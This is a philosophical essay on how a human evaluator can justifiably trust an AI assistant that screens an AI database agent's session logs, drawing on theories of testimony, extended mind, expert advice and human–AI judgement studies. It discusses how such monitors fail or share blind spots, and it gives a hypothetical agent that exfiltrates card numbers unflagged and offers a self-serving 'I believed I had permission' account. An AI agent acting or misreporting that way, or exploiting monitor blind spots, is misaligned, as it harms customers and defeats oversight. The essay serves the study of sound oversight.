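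Coherent testimony is only weak evidence that a witness is reliable, because some kinds of error leave it coherent. The *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy* describes a suggestion by Alvin Goldman that if vision were unreliable, it might be randomly unreliable, and people would notice because their visual beliefs would constantly clash. The encyclopedia notes that vision might instead be *systematically* unreliable, and then nobody would notice. Similarly, an assistant that always treats "ref_4" as harmless will be consistent about it even if it is wrong.

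### Getting out of the circle

To repair the argument, the evaluator needs to replace the assistant's second reading in step 2. She has several options, each with its own weakness.

The overseer can test the assistant on cases whose answers someone else already knows, such as breaches that a colleague has planted in the logs. The colleague should keep his list where the assistant can't read it, and include clean sessions that look suspicious so that an assistant can't get a perfect score by flagging everything. He also needs plenty of cases. An assistant that misses one planted breach in ten will find all of a set of twenty about 12% of the time, but all of a set of sixty only about 0.2% of the time. Planted faults may be easier to find than the agent's own, a weakness of the test that Ghanem's ratio highlights.

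This method can easily become circular again. If the colleague is busy and asks the same assistant to generate the planted breaches, it will tend to produce the kinds it can recognise. If he also asks it to mark the results, step 2 again relies on the assistant to check its own work.

Ordinary software is a second source. The evaluator can compare the assistant's count of how often the agent opened the payment table with a script's count or, better still, with the payment system's own access records. Neither count shows whether the agent had a good reason to open it. It matters little if the assistant wrote the script, as long as it is short and she can read it herself or test it on a few sessions where she knows the count. She needs a way to check the script that doesn't depend on the assistant.

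The third option is for her to read a hundred random sessions unaided during the first month with a new assistant, and to record her own verdicts before she sees the assistant's. She will miss things too, so she can't treat her verdicts as the right answers. But where the two disagree, someone can check the log to see which verdict was right. Faults that both missed will stay hidden, which is a reason to combine this method with planted cases and scripts.

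The comparison period works best early. After two years with the assistant, an evaluator may look for the same things it does, as the intensive-care clinician came to do with her warning system, and her agreement with it will then mean less. An evaluator who skipped the comparison period can't make it up later, but a newcomer or a colleague from another office could take her place.

None of this requires the evaluator to distrust the assistant from then on. Before any test, she might think it equally likely that the assistant misses 50 faults in 100 or only 10, and so should expect it to miss 30. Barnett's principle for doubtful sources similarly weights each possible level of reliability by its probability. An outside check can change these weights, and she can then rely on the assistant as far as the new weights justify.

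### Sources that nobody can check from outside

Each of these checks relies on something else, such as the colleague's list, the script or the evaluator's eyesight. A critic can ask the evaluator how she knows that those are reliable, and then how she knows that her answer is reliable. Eventually she will have to use something she has already relied on.

The philosopher William Alston argued that people can't check their basic ways of forming beliefs, such as perception, memory and reasoning, without relying on them. To compile a track record for perception, someone has to find out whether a sample of past perceptual beliefs were true, and the only way to do that is to look, listen or touch again. If all knowledge rests on sources that nobody can check from outside, it may seem unfair to demand an outside check of an AI assistant.

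Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, describes his results on this circle as mixed but mostly optimistic. On his account, perception can justify people's beliefs as long as it is reliable, even if they haven't first established that it is. If it is reliable, the beliefs in the track record are justified, and so is the conclusion drawn from them.

An overseer can't make much use of this argument. Alston later conceded that crystal-ball gazing, if reliable, could also be shown to be reliable by its track record. He compared this to offering "a stone instead of bread", because people ask whether a source is reliable in order to tell the trustworthy ones from the rest. The evaluator asks about her assistant for the same reason, and the argument doesn't help her tell a good assistant from a crystal ball, since it would work equally well for either if that one were reliable.

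Alston's practical defence of perception is more useful here. He argued that people can't look into any question without some way of forming beliefs, and that they could replace their established ways "only with extreme difficulty if at all". The *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy* objects that a sceptic could accept all this, because it shows that trusting perception is sensible, not that perception is accurate. It adds that Alston later gave the argument up. But the argument helps show how an AI assistant differs from perception, memory and reasoning. The evaluator can switch to another assistant or read fifty sessions without one, but nobody can suspend those faculties to see whether the results improve.

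She also has an independent way to check the assistant. When she compares its count with the access records, she uses her own eyes and reasoning, which didn't come from the assistant. If her checking has to stop somewhere, it can stop at these faculties, because anyone who reads her finding, even a critic, has to rely on them too.

Barnett similarly suggests that people may trust their own faculties without first having reason to think them reliable, but need such a reason before trusting outside sources such as gauges and strangers. A defender of the extended view could then argue that if the assistant is part of the evaluator's mind, it is one of her own faculties, and she may trust it by default as she trusts her memory.

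On Clark's conditions, an AI assistant becomes part of an overseer's mind partly because she no longer scrutinises it, so her failure to check it would, oddly, excuse her from checking it. Carter and Kallestrup's conditions rule this out, because a tool has to pass a non-circular test before it counts as part of her mind. They take the same view of an implant that someone has had from birth. It would not count until the person was mature enough to endorse it as reliable and had done so.

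Someone who accepts Clark's conditions and rejects theirs needs another reason to refuse the assistant default trust. A plausible one is that people trust perception and memory by default because they can't manage without them and have nothing more basic to test them with, not because these are inside them. If so, the assistant doesn't qualify for default trust, whether or not it is part of the overseer's mind.

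The harder cases are those in which people can't do the work without the assistant, as METR's investigators couldn't in the time they had. But people who can't do a job without a tool may still be able to test it. The investigators could spot-check the agents' work, and with more time they could have planted findings in the transcripts and seen whether the analysis agents reported them. An office loses this ability only when nobody in it can read a log unaided, since nobody could then write a convincing planted breach or say which of two conflicting verdicts was right. If a few people stay in practice, the office can still test its assistant, even if they read only a tiny fraction of the logs.

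## Treating AI output as testimony

The evaluator might also try to keep her assistant from becoming part of her mind by treating its reports as testimony about logs she hasn't read. When a colleague reads session 2,417 and tells her it was clean, nobody concludes that the colleague has become part of her. If she takes the assistant's reports in the same way, the assistant influences her judgement from outside, and premise 3 of the overlap argument seems to be false.

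What this would ask of her depends on why anyone may believe what other people tell them, and philosophers disagree about that.

### When a hearer may believe a speaker

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes *reductionists*, who trace their view back to David Hume. They hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, and that these reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. She must also have no unanswered *defeaters*, meaning evidence that the report is false. Global reductionists accept reasons to think that people's reports are generally true, while local reductionists require reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion.

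The local version suits the evaluator better, because people's general honesty isn't evidence that a language model is reliable. Under this version, she would test the assistant on logs like the ones she is reviewing. The vendor's published accuracy figures are also testimony, so she could rely on them only if she had her own reasons to trust the vendor. She also couldn't rely on the assistant's account of its own record.

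*Non-reductionists*, among them Thomas Reid, think this asks too much of people. A traveller who asks a stranger the way to her hotel knows almost nothing about him, yet she seems entitled to believe his answer. Non-reductionists hold that a hearer may believe what she is told unless she has a defeater, though some add that she must stay alert for one. Reid's reason was that humans naturally tend to tell the truth, to believe others and to sense when they shouldn't. That is no reason to trust an AI assistant, so a non-reductionist who wanted to extend this view to AI would need a different one.

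The default rule also gives an odd result in the evaluator's case. Suppose the assistant missed 20 breaches among the 3,969 sessions it didn't flag. About 99.5% of its clean verdicts are then true, and the rule allows her to believe each one because she has no evidence against any in particular. But her finding that the agent committed no breaches beyond the three she confirmed is false. Reductionists face the same difficulty, since someone can have good reasons to trust each report without having good reasons to believe that all of them are true. Theories of testimony are mostly about when someone may believe a single report, but an overseer's finding may depend on thousands.

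According to the *assurance view*, as the philosopher Philip Nickel describes it, people can gain knowledge from others because telling someone something also assures her of it. Moran, in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, accordingly distinguishes believing a speaker from believing a statement. A fingerprint in a shop is evidence that someone was there whether or not he meant to leave it, but nobody can assure another person by accident. In *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, Hinchman (2005) argues that a speaker who tells someone something intends to give her a reason to believe it, and intends her to recognise this intention and get the reason by recognising it. The hearer does recognise these intentions, and the speaker takes on part of the responsibility for what she comes to believe.

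An overseer who held this view would need someone to vouch for the assistant's clean verdicts. The developer could do so by guaranteeing in a contract that the assistant misses no more than a certain share of breaches. Without such a guarantee, it is hard to say who has vouched for the verdicts.

Critics of the assurance view raise the case of an eavesdropper. Your friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn overhears. He assured only you, but if you and Evelyn know the same things about him, her belief seems just as good as yours. The objection applies especially well to oversight, where people often prefer to overhear. METR's investigators learned much from messages that the attacking agents had written to one another, and an agent has less reason to mislead a reader it doesn't expect.

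### No speaker behind the words

All of this assumes that an assistant can testify. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, denies it. When people assert something in public, the essay argues, they stake some of their reputation on it, and others can question them, compare their claims and remember who turned out to be wrong. A sentence from a language model has nobody behind it who takes part in any of this. Its main argument comes to something like this:

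1. To testify that something is so, a speaker must stake something on it and answer for it if it is false.
2. A language model stakes nothing and can't answer for what it produces.
3. So a language model's output isn't testimony.

Parts of the case for step 2 are weak. The essay treats text from a language model as closed to inquiry, but the evaluator can ask her assistant for the log lines behind a claim and read them. Anyone can also keep a record of how often each version of a model is right. Step 2 is still probably true, at least for now, because a bad record has no consequences for the model and people usually blame someone else for its mistakes. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, quotes the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's remark that when a computer gives false information, we blame the programmer or our own use of the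 program.

Step 1 is more doubtful. Jennifer Lackey points to Sylvia Plath's diaries, published after her death. Plath may never have meant anyone to read them, and nobody can question her about them, yet readers learn about her life from them. Or suppose a driver finds an unsigned note under her windscreen wiper that reads "Your left brake light is out." She can't trace the writer or hold him to what he wrote, but most people would still say that someone had told her about the light. A defender can reply that Plath and the note's writer were at least the kind of beings that can answer for their words. That rescues step 1 but reduces it to little more than the claim that only persons testify, which is the point in dispute.

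The conclusion also matters less than it sounds. Elizabeth Fricker calls recorded train announcements "fake testimony", but she accepts that a passenger who discovers that the voice is automatic still has her basis for believing it. The evaluator could likewise learn from an assistant that never testifies. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026), however, argues that a language model inherits the products of people's testimony without the standing of a testifier, and that this inheritance supports the model's claims only if its selection and training preserved the corrections that kept the original claims accurate.

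The LessWrong essay also argues that even if language models turned out to have minds, text that a person takes from a model still wouldn't be *her* testimony. The evaluator's finding is published under her signature, but for most of the sessions she can testify only that an assistant didn't flag them.

### Halfway positions and full defences

Freiman thinks the problem is the concept of testimony, which philosophers built around people. In a companion paper, *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI* (2024), he argues that beliefs acquired from conversational AI fit neither the usual account of testimony nor the account of instruments, which concerns signs and readings. He and Boaz Miller had earlier introduced the term "quasi-testimony", but he now prefers "AI-testimony" and sets three conditions for it. First, the output must state a proposition or let the user infer one.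 Second, an AI must have generated it, with no other person directly involved. Third, receiving it must feel to the user much like receiving a person's testimony, which is a matter of degree.

Under the third condition, a summary in fluent paragraphs would be AI-testimony, while a column of session numbers marked "yes" or "no" would hardly qualify, even if both came from the same analysis and contained the same mistakes. The condition is about how the report strikes the evaluator, so she can't use it to judge how far to rely on the report.

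Freiman also holds that questions of trust and responsibility should be directed to the people and institutions behind the technology, though he leaves open how to divide responsibility among them. If the assistant's developer also made the database agent, an overseer deciding whether to trust the assistant would then be deciding whether to trust the company whose product is under review.

Others see no need for a halfway category. In *How is "AI testimony" possible?* (2026), Weng Hong defends AI testimony outright and argues that quasi-testimony adds nothing. In a student paper, *Can Machines Testify?* (2026), Cummins argues that the human-centred conditions reflect intuition and that the structure of testimony does not require them.

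The boldest defence is Cappelen and Dever's *Going Whole Hog* (2025), according to which sophisticated language models are full linguistic and cognitive agents with beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions. Cappelen and Dever leave consciousness aside. They start from ordinary observations of what the models do:

1. Models such as ChatGPT answer questions.
2. Answering a question implies knowing something, and knowing something implies believing it.
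3. So these models have beliefs.

They argue in a similar way from a model's actions to its intentions. If a model has beliefs and intends to convey them, there is a speaker behind its words after all.

The argument depends on what "answer" means. The evaluator could write a script that takes a session number and prints how often the agent opened the payment table in that session. If she enters 2,417 and it prints "12", the script has answered her question in a loose sense, but it plainly believes nothing. In a stricter sense, answering means saying something one means as a reply, but then step 1 assumes much of what sceptics deny. Cappelen and Dever can respond that their case is evidential, and that an assistant handles thousands of unforeseen questions and follow-ups that no counting script could. That is some evidence of a difference, but how strongly it supports belief depends on whether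 one already thinks such behaviour is possible without belief.

If AI output counted as testimony, the evaluator would have a genuine second party, but that party would have intentions of its own and could lie to her.

Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a master's thesis, avoids the dispute. He proposes that philosophers proceed *as if* an AI were a human testifier, without claiming that it is one, in the way a scientist reasons about one system by studying another that resembles it. He adapts three conditions from the philosopher of science Mary Hesse:

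- The human testifier and the AI must share observable features, such as a track record.
- Those features must explain the property of interest in the human case, such as being the better source to rely on.
- No known difference between the two may break that connection in the AI's case.

One of Bell's examples is a person choosing between two experts without having their expertise. People consider whether other experts agree, each expert's record and any sign of bias. Bell thinks the same things help in choosing between two AI systems, and that none of the differences he lists between people and AI prevents this.

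But one difference on his list, the data a model learned from, does cause a problem. Agreement among experts is good evidence to the extent that they could have gone wrong separately, and choosing AI systems from different providers doesn't guarantee that. Bell could answer this, because he lets people adjust the imagined testifier. For a medical chatbot with a flat manner, he suggests imagining a nurse without normal emotional responses. The evaluator could likewise imagine two witnesses who learned everything they know from the same teacher. However, she would already have to know about the shared training, because she couldn't discover it by imagining witnesses. Bell himself says that his method is probably the wrong one where an AI's internal make-up matters, and whether the assistant shares the target's blind spots depends on that make-up.

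This dispute may not matter for many purposes. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), who work at Google, argue that for ethics and safety it matters how these systems affect people's knowledge, whether or not the systems have justified beliefs. They would base trust on demonstrated competence, on whether people can show the system's claims to be false, and on good intellectual conduct such as acknowledging uncertainty. An evaluator can check the first two without deciding whether her assistant has a mind.

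### When the witness is the accused

If the assistant's output is testimony, then the evaluator and the assistant are two parties, as the proposal promised. This gives the evaluator distinctness, the least valuable of the kinds of independence that people want from oversight.

A court doesn't accept a defendant's denial just because the judge and the defendant are separate parties. When the database agent explains its own session, it is testifying about its own conduct. A copy of the same model is too similar to the agent to be an independent witness, and the vendor's built-in summariser is too closely tied to it. The overseer is separate from all three, but she should still hesitate before accepting their accounts.

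The agent's own explanation may also be a product of its training. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, applies two conditions from the theory of testimony to decide when a language model's statements about its own "mind" are evidence for what they report. Roughly, the words must be about the state in question (reference), and that state must help produce them (causation). She traced the wording of models' standard denial that they are conscious and found it almost absent from the vast body of text used in initial training, but frequent in the small set of example dialogues used later. The denial is therefore better evidence about those dialogues than about anything inside the model. "I believed I had permission" could have a similar origin. Petruzella (2025), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, calls the general problem the *credibility trap*: once training has shaped a system's statements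 about itself, any answer it gives may be a product of that training.

Regulators are in a comparable position when they work from a company's own statements, as they constantly do. Much of a tax office's work, for example, starts from taxpayers' own declarations, yet the office is clearly separate from the taxpayers. The system works tolerably well because a false declaration is an offence, the office can demand receipts, and in many countries employers and banks report the same income directly. An evaluator can ask for log lines, which are something like receipts, and check the payment system's access records, which are something like a bank's report. But she has no equivalent of the penalty unless she can hold the assistant's developer to a guarantee.

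Tax inspectors also believe an admission more readily than a denial. The evaluator currently does the reverse, but she could follow their example. If a copy of the database agent's model reports a breach by the agent, its similarity to the agent gives her no reason to discount the report. If it reports no breach, the similarity is a reason for her to read some of the sessions herself.

### Whether she can choose to hear a claim

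The proposal also assumes that the evaluator can decide to take the assistant's output as someone's word, which is easy in one way. Petruzella borrows a distinction between an *informant*, whom people question and hold to account, and a mere source of information, such as a thermometer. He argues that chatbots' conversational style and use of the first person invite people to treat them as informants, and that anyone who wants to treat them as mere sources has to resist the design. His evidence is introspection and how the products work, which he acknowledges falls short of formal social science.

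An evaluator can treat an AI assistant as an informant in conversation and later forget which claims came from it. If she accepts the count of twelve visits to the payment table in its summary, by the afternoon she may treat "twelve" as a fact about the case. If someone asked her the next day how she knew, she might say that it was in the logs. She believed the assistant, but she never weighed the claim as the assistant's. On Hinchman's account, nobody told her anything, because she never recognised an intention to give her a reason. On Lackey's looser definition, an act of communication is testimony if the hearer reasonably takes it to convey the information, as the evaluator did, although Lackey also thinks that only persons can testify. Whether "testimony" describes what happened therefore depends on the theory, and under the looser definition the word doesn't imply that she kept the assistant's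 claims separate from her own thinking.

Some of what she takes from the assistant isn't a claim. The order in which it lists the sessions, for example, affects which ones she reads while she is fresh. Most important, the assistant didn't mention session 2,417, so it never told her the session was clean. If she had asked for every possible breach, she could fairly infer from the omission that it had found none there, and Freiman's first condition allows for inferred propositions. But the assistant would also have omitted the session if the file had failed to load.

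She can do something about this by asking for an explicit verdict on each session, with the lines that support it, and by keeping the attribution in her own report. She can vouch for the statement "The assistant flagged no breach in 3,969 sessions that nobody else read." The attribution also lets her readers trace the claim, which people should be able to do, according to the LessWrong essay. In its example, David thinks badly of Alice because Carol and Bob have each told him something bad about her, and he doesn't know that both of them heard it from Eve.

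### Being told by part of one's own system

The proposal defeats the overlap argument only if testimony and extended cognition exclude each other, so that a source of testimony to the evaluator cannot also be part of her thinking. There are several reasons to doubt that they exclude each other.

On the ships Hutchins studied, the bearing observer reads a number and tells it to the recorder. This is testimony on any of the theories above, between two sailors who can be held responsible for what they say, and it is also a step in the navigation team's thinking. *Socially Distributed Cognition and the Epistemology of Testimony* builds its account of testimony on such systems. It drops the usual requirements that the individual speaker be competent and honest and that the individual hearer be good at telling whether the speaker is. If that approach is right, testimony is one way the parts of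 a thinking system work together.

The same could be true of a single mind as well as a team, because people often take each other's word as automatically as Clark's second condition requires. A man whose wife keeps the family calendar asks her when the dentist's appointment is, hears "Thursday at ten" and writes it down. He knows that she is telling him, and he doesn't think of doubting her. If Clark and Chalmers are right that another person can hold some of one's beliefs, she is both his informant and part of his memory. A trusted assistant could likewise be both the evaluator's informant and part of her mind. On Clark's conditions, scrutiny would take the assistant out of her mind, but she can take someone's word without scrutinizing it.

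Goldberg (2012), in *Epistemic extendedness, testimony, and the epistemology of instrument-based belief*, nearly reverses the proposal. He argues that forming a belief on someone's testimony is a process that extends across both people, while forming one by looking at a clock is not. Gerken, in *Critical Study of Goldberg's Relying on Others*, describes the thesis as the claim that the reliability of a hearer's belief depends partly on the processes that produced the testimony. On this view, assessing an overseer's belief would include assessing the assistant's workings if the assistant is a testifier, but not if it is an instrument. Goldberg's claim is about how to assess beliefs, and it doesn't require the speaker's brain to be part of the hearer's mind.

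The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the two cases that motivate him. In both, Wilma knows Fred to be reliable, and he tells her that Barney has been at a conference all day. In the first case Fred knows this. In the second he makes it up, and it happens to be true. Nothing in Wilma's head differs between the two cases, but she seems to know where Barney was only in the first.

Suppose two equally careful evaluators receive the same summary of 4,000 sessions, word for word, and it is entirely correct. One evaluator's assistant read every session. The other's ran out of time after 300, wrote the rest from the file names, and was right by luck. Only the first evaluator's finding deserves confidence. Goldberg's remarks about computers suggest that he would treat both assistants like the clock and leave their workings out of the process by which the evaluators formed their beliefs. It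 would be a mistake for overseers to ignore those workings as a result, because they are the only difference between the two findings. A reviewer deciding which finding to trust has to look at how each assistant produced its summary, whether or not she considers the summary testimony.

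## Treating AI output as advice

A doctor who tells a patient that his cartilage is torn is giving testimony. If she then recommends an operation, she is giving *advice*, which concerns a decision that is still his to make. He can believe everything she said about the cartilage and still decline, perhaps because he can't take six weeks off work. Someone who rejects testimony usually thinks the speaker is wrong or unreliable, but someone who rejects advice may only weigh the reasons differently.

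Some of what the evaluator's assistant produces is close to testimony, such as "The agent opened the payment table twelve times." A list of 31 sessions to read is advice about how to spend her week, and a draft conclusion that the agent kept to its permissions is advice about what to sign. She can weigh a recommendation without deciding whether an AI system can be a speaker. If she treats all of the assistant's output as something to weigh before she makes up her mind, she seems to keep her own judgement, which the overlap argument had put in doubt.

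### Replacing reasons or adding to them

Not everyone agrees that people should weigh what an expert tells them. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority's word replaces the reasons a person already has, and Linda Zagzebski extended his account to belief. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, explains the idea with Zagzebski's example of a red light. A driver who accepts the law's authority still knows that she is in a hurry, but this no longer counts towards her decision about whether to stop. Philosophers call a reason that replaces others in this way *preemptive*.

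Raz argues mainly from track records that the evaluator can reach the assistant's level only by letting its verdicts replace hers. Suppose they each judge the same 100 doubtful sessions. The assistant judges 90 correctly, she judges 60 correctly, and their errors are independent. They then disagree on 42 sessions, and the assistant is right on 36 of those. If she always adopts its verdict, she gets 90 right. If she gives its verdict extra weight but still sides with herself in a third of the disagreements, more or less at random, she keeps 14 of her own verdicts, about 12 of them wrong, and gets only 80 right.

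Zagzebski also cites experiments with animals. When a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red light flashes the rest, people tend to predict green 75% of the time, which would make them right in about 62.5% of cases. Rats always choose green, so they are right in 75% of cases.

Lackey replies that the evaluator could get the same 90 right without setting aside any of her own reasons, by giving the assistant's verdict enough weight to always outweigh them. She could get 95 right if the payment system's access records showed that the assistant was wrong about five sessions and she overruled it only on those. But to do this she has to count her own evidence against the assistant's verdict, which the preemptive view rules out.

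A similar difficulty arises when an authority recommends something absurd. Zagzebski imagines a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life, and allows that the patient may conclude that the doctor is not an authority. Lackey asks how the prescription could seem absurd to a patient whose own evidence no longer counts. *Preemptive Authority*, which defends the preemptive view, answers that outrageousness alone is a poor reason to reject an expert's judgement, since some outrageous judgements are true, and that laypeople have other grounds for rejecting some of the false ones. That is reasonable advice for a layperson judging claims about physics, but it is less helpful to an overseer, whose job includes following up whatever looks wrong.

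Lackey points out that if expert witnesses had preemptive authority, jurors would be largely superfluous. The evaluator would be too if she gave her assistant that authority. Her findings might be very accurate, but Article 14 expects an overseer to be able to disregard or override an AI system's output, and she has no basis for doing so if her own reasons no longer count. Only the weighing model can therefore support human oversight on the question the overseer has to answer. She can still treat the assistant as an authority on smaller matters. If she has tested its counts against a script, she may as well accept its count of twelve and use her own judgement to decide whether the agent had a good reason to open the table.

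In Lackey's model, experts are always advisers, and what they say is evidence to weigh along with everything else. Good advisers explain their reasons, listen and answer questions, so people can recognise a good one even when they can't tell which expert is more reliable. These qualities are less helpful for judging AI, since a language model can be just as patient and clear when it is wrong. Lackey also requires advisers to be reliable, but the evaluator has to check that some other way.

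Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, takes the dispute to AI and also sides with weighing, partly because AI systems show no hesitation or self-doubt that might warn a user. On Lange's account, someone should defer by default to a system with a proven record, but withhold deference in four situations:

- the question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system;
- evidence suggests that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors;
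- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees;
- the user has reasons of her own that the system plausibly didn't consider.

Lange sees this as a reason for human oversight that doesn't depend on moral values, because someone has to notice when one of these situations arises. But nothing about the 3,969 unflagged sessions prompts the evaluator not to defer, so the result is the same as if the assistant's verdict had replaced hers. Lange accepts that few current AI systems would easily qualify for this kind of deference.

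### Measuring how much advice someone takes

Psychologists have a way to measure how much weight people give to advice. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a person makes an initial judgement, receives the adviser's, and then makes a final one. When the judgements are numbers, researchers can calculate the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

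Suppose the evaluator expects about 20 breaches this month, the assistant estimates 60, and she settles on 30. She has moved 10 of the 40 breaches between the two estimates, so the weight she gave its estimate is 10/40, or 0.25. The weight would be 0 if she had stayed at 20 and 1 if she had adopted 60.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, reports an average of 0.51 on a normalised version of this measure, so the experts moved roughly halfway towards the AI's assessment. They seemed to rely on it more under time pressure. Whether a weight of 0.51 is good or bad depends on how often the advice was right. The researchers also had to exclude cases where the advice matched the initial judgement, because these would have meant dividing by zero. So if an overseer and her assistant both wrongly think "ref_4" is harmless, the measure leaves out a case in which they share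 a blind spot.

The formula also requires an initial estimate, and the evaluator never formed one about session 2,417. People can take advice without having a view of their own. A tourist who asks a hotel clerk where to eat and goes there has taken advice and made his own decision. But he hasn't weighed the clerk's suggestion against anything, and weighing was supposed to keep the evaluator's judgement her own.

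She can take a few minutes to form an initial view of the month as a whole before she opens the summary. If similar agents have usually committed between 10 and 30 breaches in 4,000 sessions, and the assistant's flags lead her to only three, she has a reason to doubt the assistant or to read further. But she still won't have a view of any particular session.

If nobody has read a session, the accurate verdict on it is "I don't know", but AI advice seems to make people less willing to say so. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this effect even when the advice was wrong and participants had a financial reason to be accurate. Raising the stakes made participants more willing to suspend judgement and much less likely to ask for the AI's advice.

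### Judging before or after the advice

If overseers need a judgement of their own to weigh an AI's advice, they should do better when they commit to one before seeing the advice. Recent experiments support this for bad advice but not for good advice.

In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university to three groups of 80. They read 12 classroom scenarios and, for each, chose one of four teaching plans and one of four rationales. In one scenario, a student rarely speaks in class but takes notes and completes the work. The misleading advice was to call on students at random, on the assumption that the quiet student was not engaged.

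One group recorded its answers, saw the AI's recommendation, and then answered again. A second group saw the recommendation first, answered, and could then reread the scenario and revise. The third group had no AI. Each participant in the AI groups received six recommendations that matched an expert panel's answers and six that contained a plausible error. The table shows how often both the plan and the rationale matched the panel's choice.

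| | Judged first | Saw the advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Good advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |

Participants who saw misleading advice before making their own judgment copied it completely 46.8% of the time, compared with 25.8% for those who judged first. The chance to reread the scenario did not eliminate this difference. Those who judged first did about as well with misleading advice as people who had no AI.

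On these figures, judging first gains about 16 percentage points when the advice is misleading and loses 1 when it is good, so it is better overall if more than about 6% of the advice is misleading. But the loss is uncertain, and if it were as large as Yan's confidence interval allows, the threshold would be roughly 40%. Yan's participants were also students, and the AI's recommendations were wrong half the time, which is more often than an evaluator would knowingly tolerate in an assistant.

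*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with no planted errors. Seventy US doctors worked through up to six written cases, based on real patients, with a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who answered first scored 75%, which rose to 82% after they consulted the AI. Doctors who consulted the AI first scored 85%, but the difference between 82% and 85% could easily be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the doctors who consulted the AI first did 8.9 points better. This roughly fits Raz's arithmetic, since the AI alone scored higher than either group of doctors did with it, though not significantly.

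Everett and colleagues instructed the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but the transcripts suggested that it didn't always do so. An evaluator who judges first should therefore keep her verdict out of the assistant's prompt until the assistant has given its own. Otherwise the assistant may just agree with her, and she may take this as confirmation.

People who make their own judgement before seeing the AI's can also be stubborn. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), the AI correctly disagreed with people's initial judgement in 21% of cases, and they changed their minds in only 34% of those. They therefore rejected the right answer in about 14% of all cases. Employers can avoid this by combining independent judgements instead of asking one person to revise hers, as in the procedure described earlier, where a second person settles disagreements.

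For most purposes, then, whether to judge before or after seeing the AI's answer depends on how good the AI is. An overseer has more reason than a doctor to judge first, because her job is to catch the cases where an AI system is wrong. But she can't judge 4,000 sessions first, so at most she can do it for a sample and for general questions such as what would count as a breach.

### An adviser that also chose the evidence

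An overseer who judges first still bases her judgement on what she reads, which the assistant largely determines. Psychologists often distinguish fast, automatic thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Chiriatti and colleagues have proposed adding *System 0* for what AI does before either of them starts, such as filtering information and narrowing the options. In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) build on this proposal. They argue that AI shapes people's judgement at "a level that conventional oversight cannot reach". They think controlling the AI from outside won't work, so safety should come from designing the person and the AI as a single system whose parts regulate each other.

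If they are right, weighing the assistant's advice comes too late, because the evaluator weighs it against 31 sessions that the assistant also picked.

An experiment with online shopping gives this some support. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to rate four Amazon products. After reading each product's description, participants saw an AI summary of customer reviews and a few of the reviews themselves, in either order. The researchers altered the summaries so that some were positive and some negative, and some contradicted the reviews. A summary moved people's attitudes in its own direction by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came before the reviews, and by about 0.4 when it came after them. Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful, although the summaries sometimes influenced them more. An evaluator who feels that an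 AI summary barely affected her could likewise be wrong.

But the reviews had a similar influence whether people read them before or after the summary, and people sided more with the reviews when the two conflicted. So reading the original material could still change people's minds after a summary had influenced them. Choosing a camera for a friend is much easier than auditing an agent, and four reviews take only a few minutes to read, but a summary's influence doesn't seem impossible to correct.

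Gutoreva and colleagues acknowledge that System 0 is a theoretical proposal that researchers have not yet validated directly. Their clearest example is recommendation software, which selects what people see without their giving it much thought. The evaluator, by contrast, asked the assistant to filter the logs and knows that it did. She can also check its selection by reading a random sample of the unflagged sessions, even if she doesn't notice its influence on her.

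The claim is more plausible when applied to how the assistant frames the evidence. If it sorts the sessions under headings such as "debugging", she may also use those headings when she reads the random sessions. She can write down her own definition of a breach beforehand, but that protects her only on the points she thought to include.

Defenders of the advice framing can also reply that choosing the evidence is compatible with being an adviser, since human staff have always chosen it for the people they advise. A minister deciding whether to build a hospital reads a short brief by officials who have gone through a roomful of documents, and the same officials recommend what to do. People still regard the recommendation as advice and the decision as the minister's.

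The comparison also shows why the arrangement usually works. A minister hears from doctors, journalists, local politicians and the opposition, none of whom go through her staff. If an important report is missing from the brief, one of them will probably mention it, and the official knows she can then ask him why he left it out. Where one courtier controls everything that reaches a ruler, people say that the courtier is really in charge. The evaluator's independent sources are the payment system's own records, customer complaints, and the sessions she picks at random. Without any of these, she still formally makes the decision, but she has little to weigh the advice against.

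### Answering for a faulty sign-off

Suppose customers' card numbers turn up for sale three months after the evaluator signs her finding. Investigators trace them to session 2,417, in which the database agent copied them from the column "ref_4". The assistant hadn't flagged the session, and nobody had read it. What the evaluator did wrong and who shares the blame depend partly on how she should have treated the assistant.

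| The assistant as | What happened | Her possible fault | The developer's possible fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| An authority | She followed a source that was usually better than she was | Choosing the wrong source | Overstating its reliability |
| A source of testimony | She believed a false report | Believing it without good reason | Vouching for it |
| An adviser | She made a bad decision | Not weighing the recommendation | Supplying a careless adviser |
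| Part of her mind | She overlooked the breach herself | Not looking after her own thinking | Changing the model without telling her |

She is least at fault under the authority framing. If the assistant was more reliable than she was, deferring to it was reasonable, because doing so would give a better overall record even with an occasional missed breach.

If the assistant was an adviser, the overseer still made the decision. Bad advice may reduce her blame, as it often does for someone who followed a competent lawyer's advice. But it is a weaker excuse for her than for a lawyer's client, because her employer pays her to catch mistakes by AI systems.

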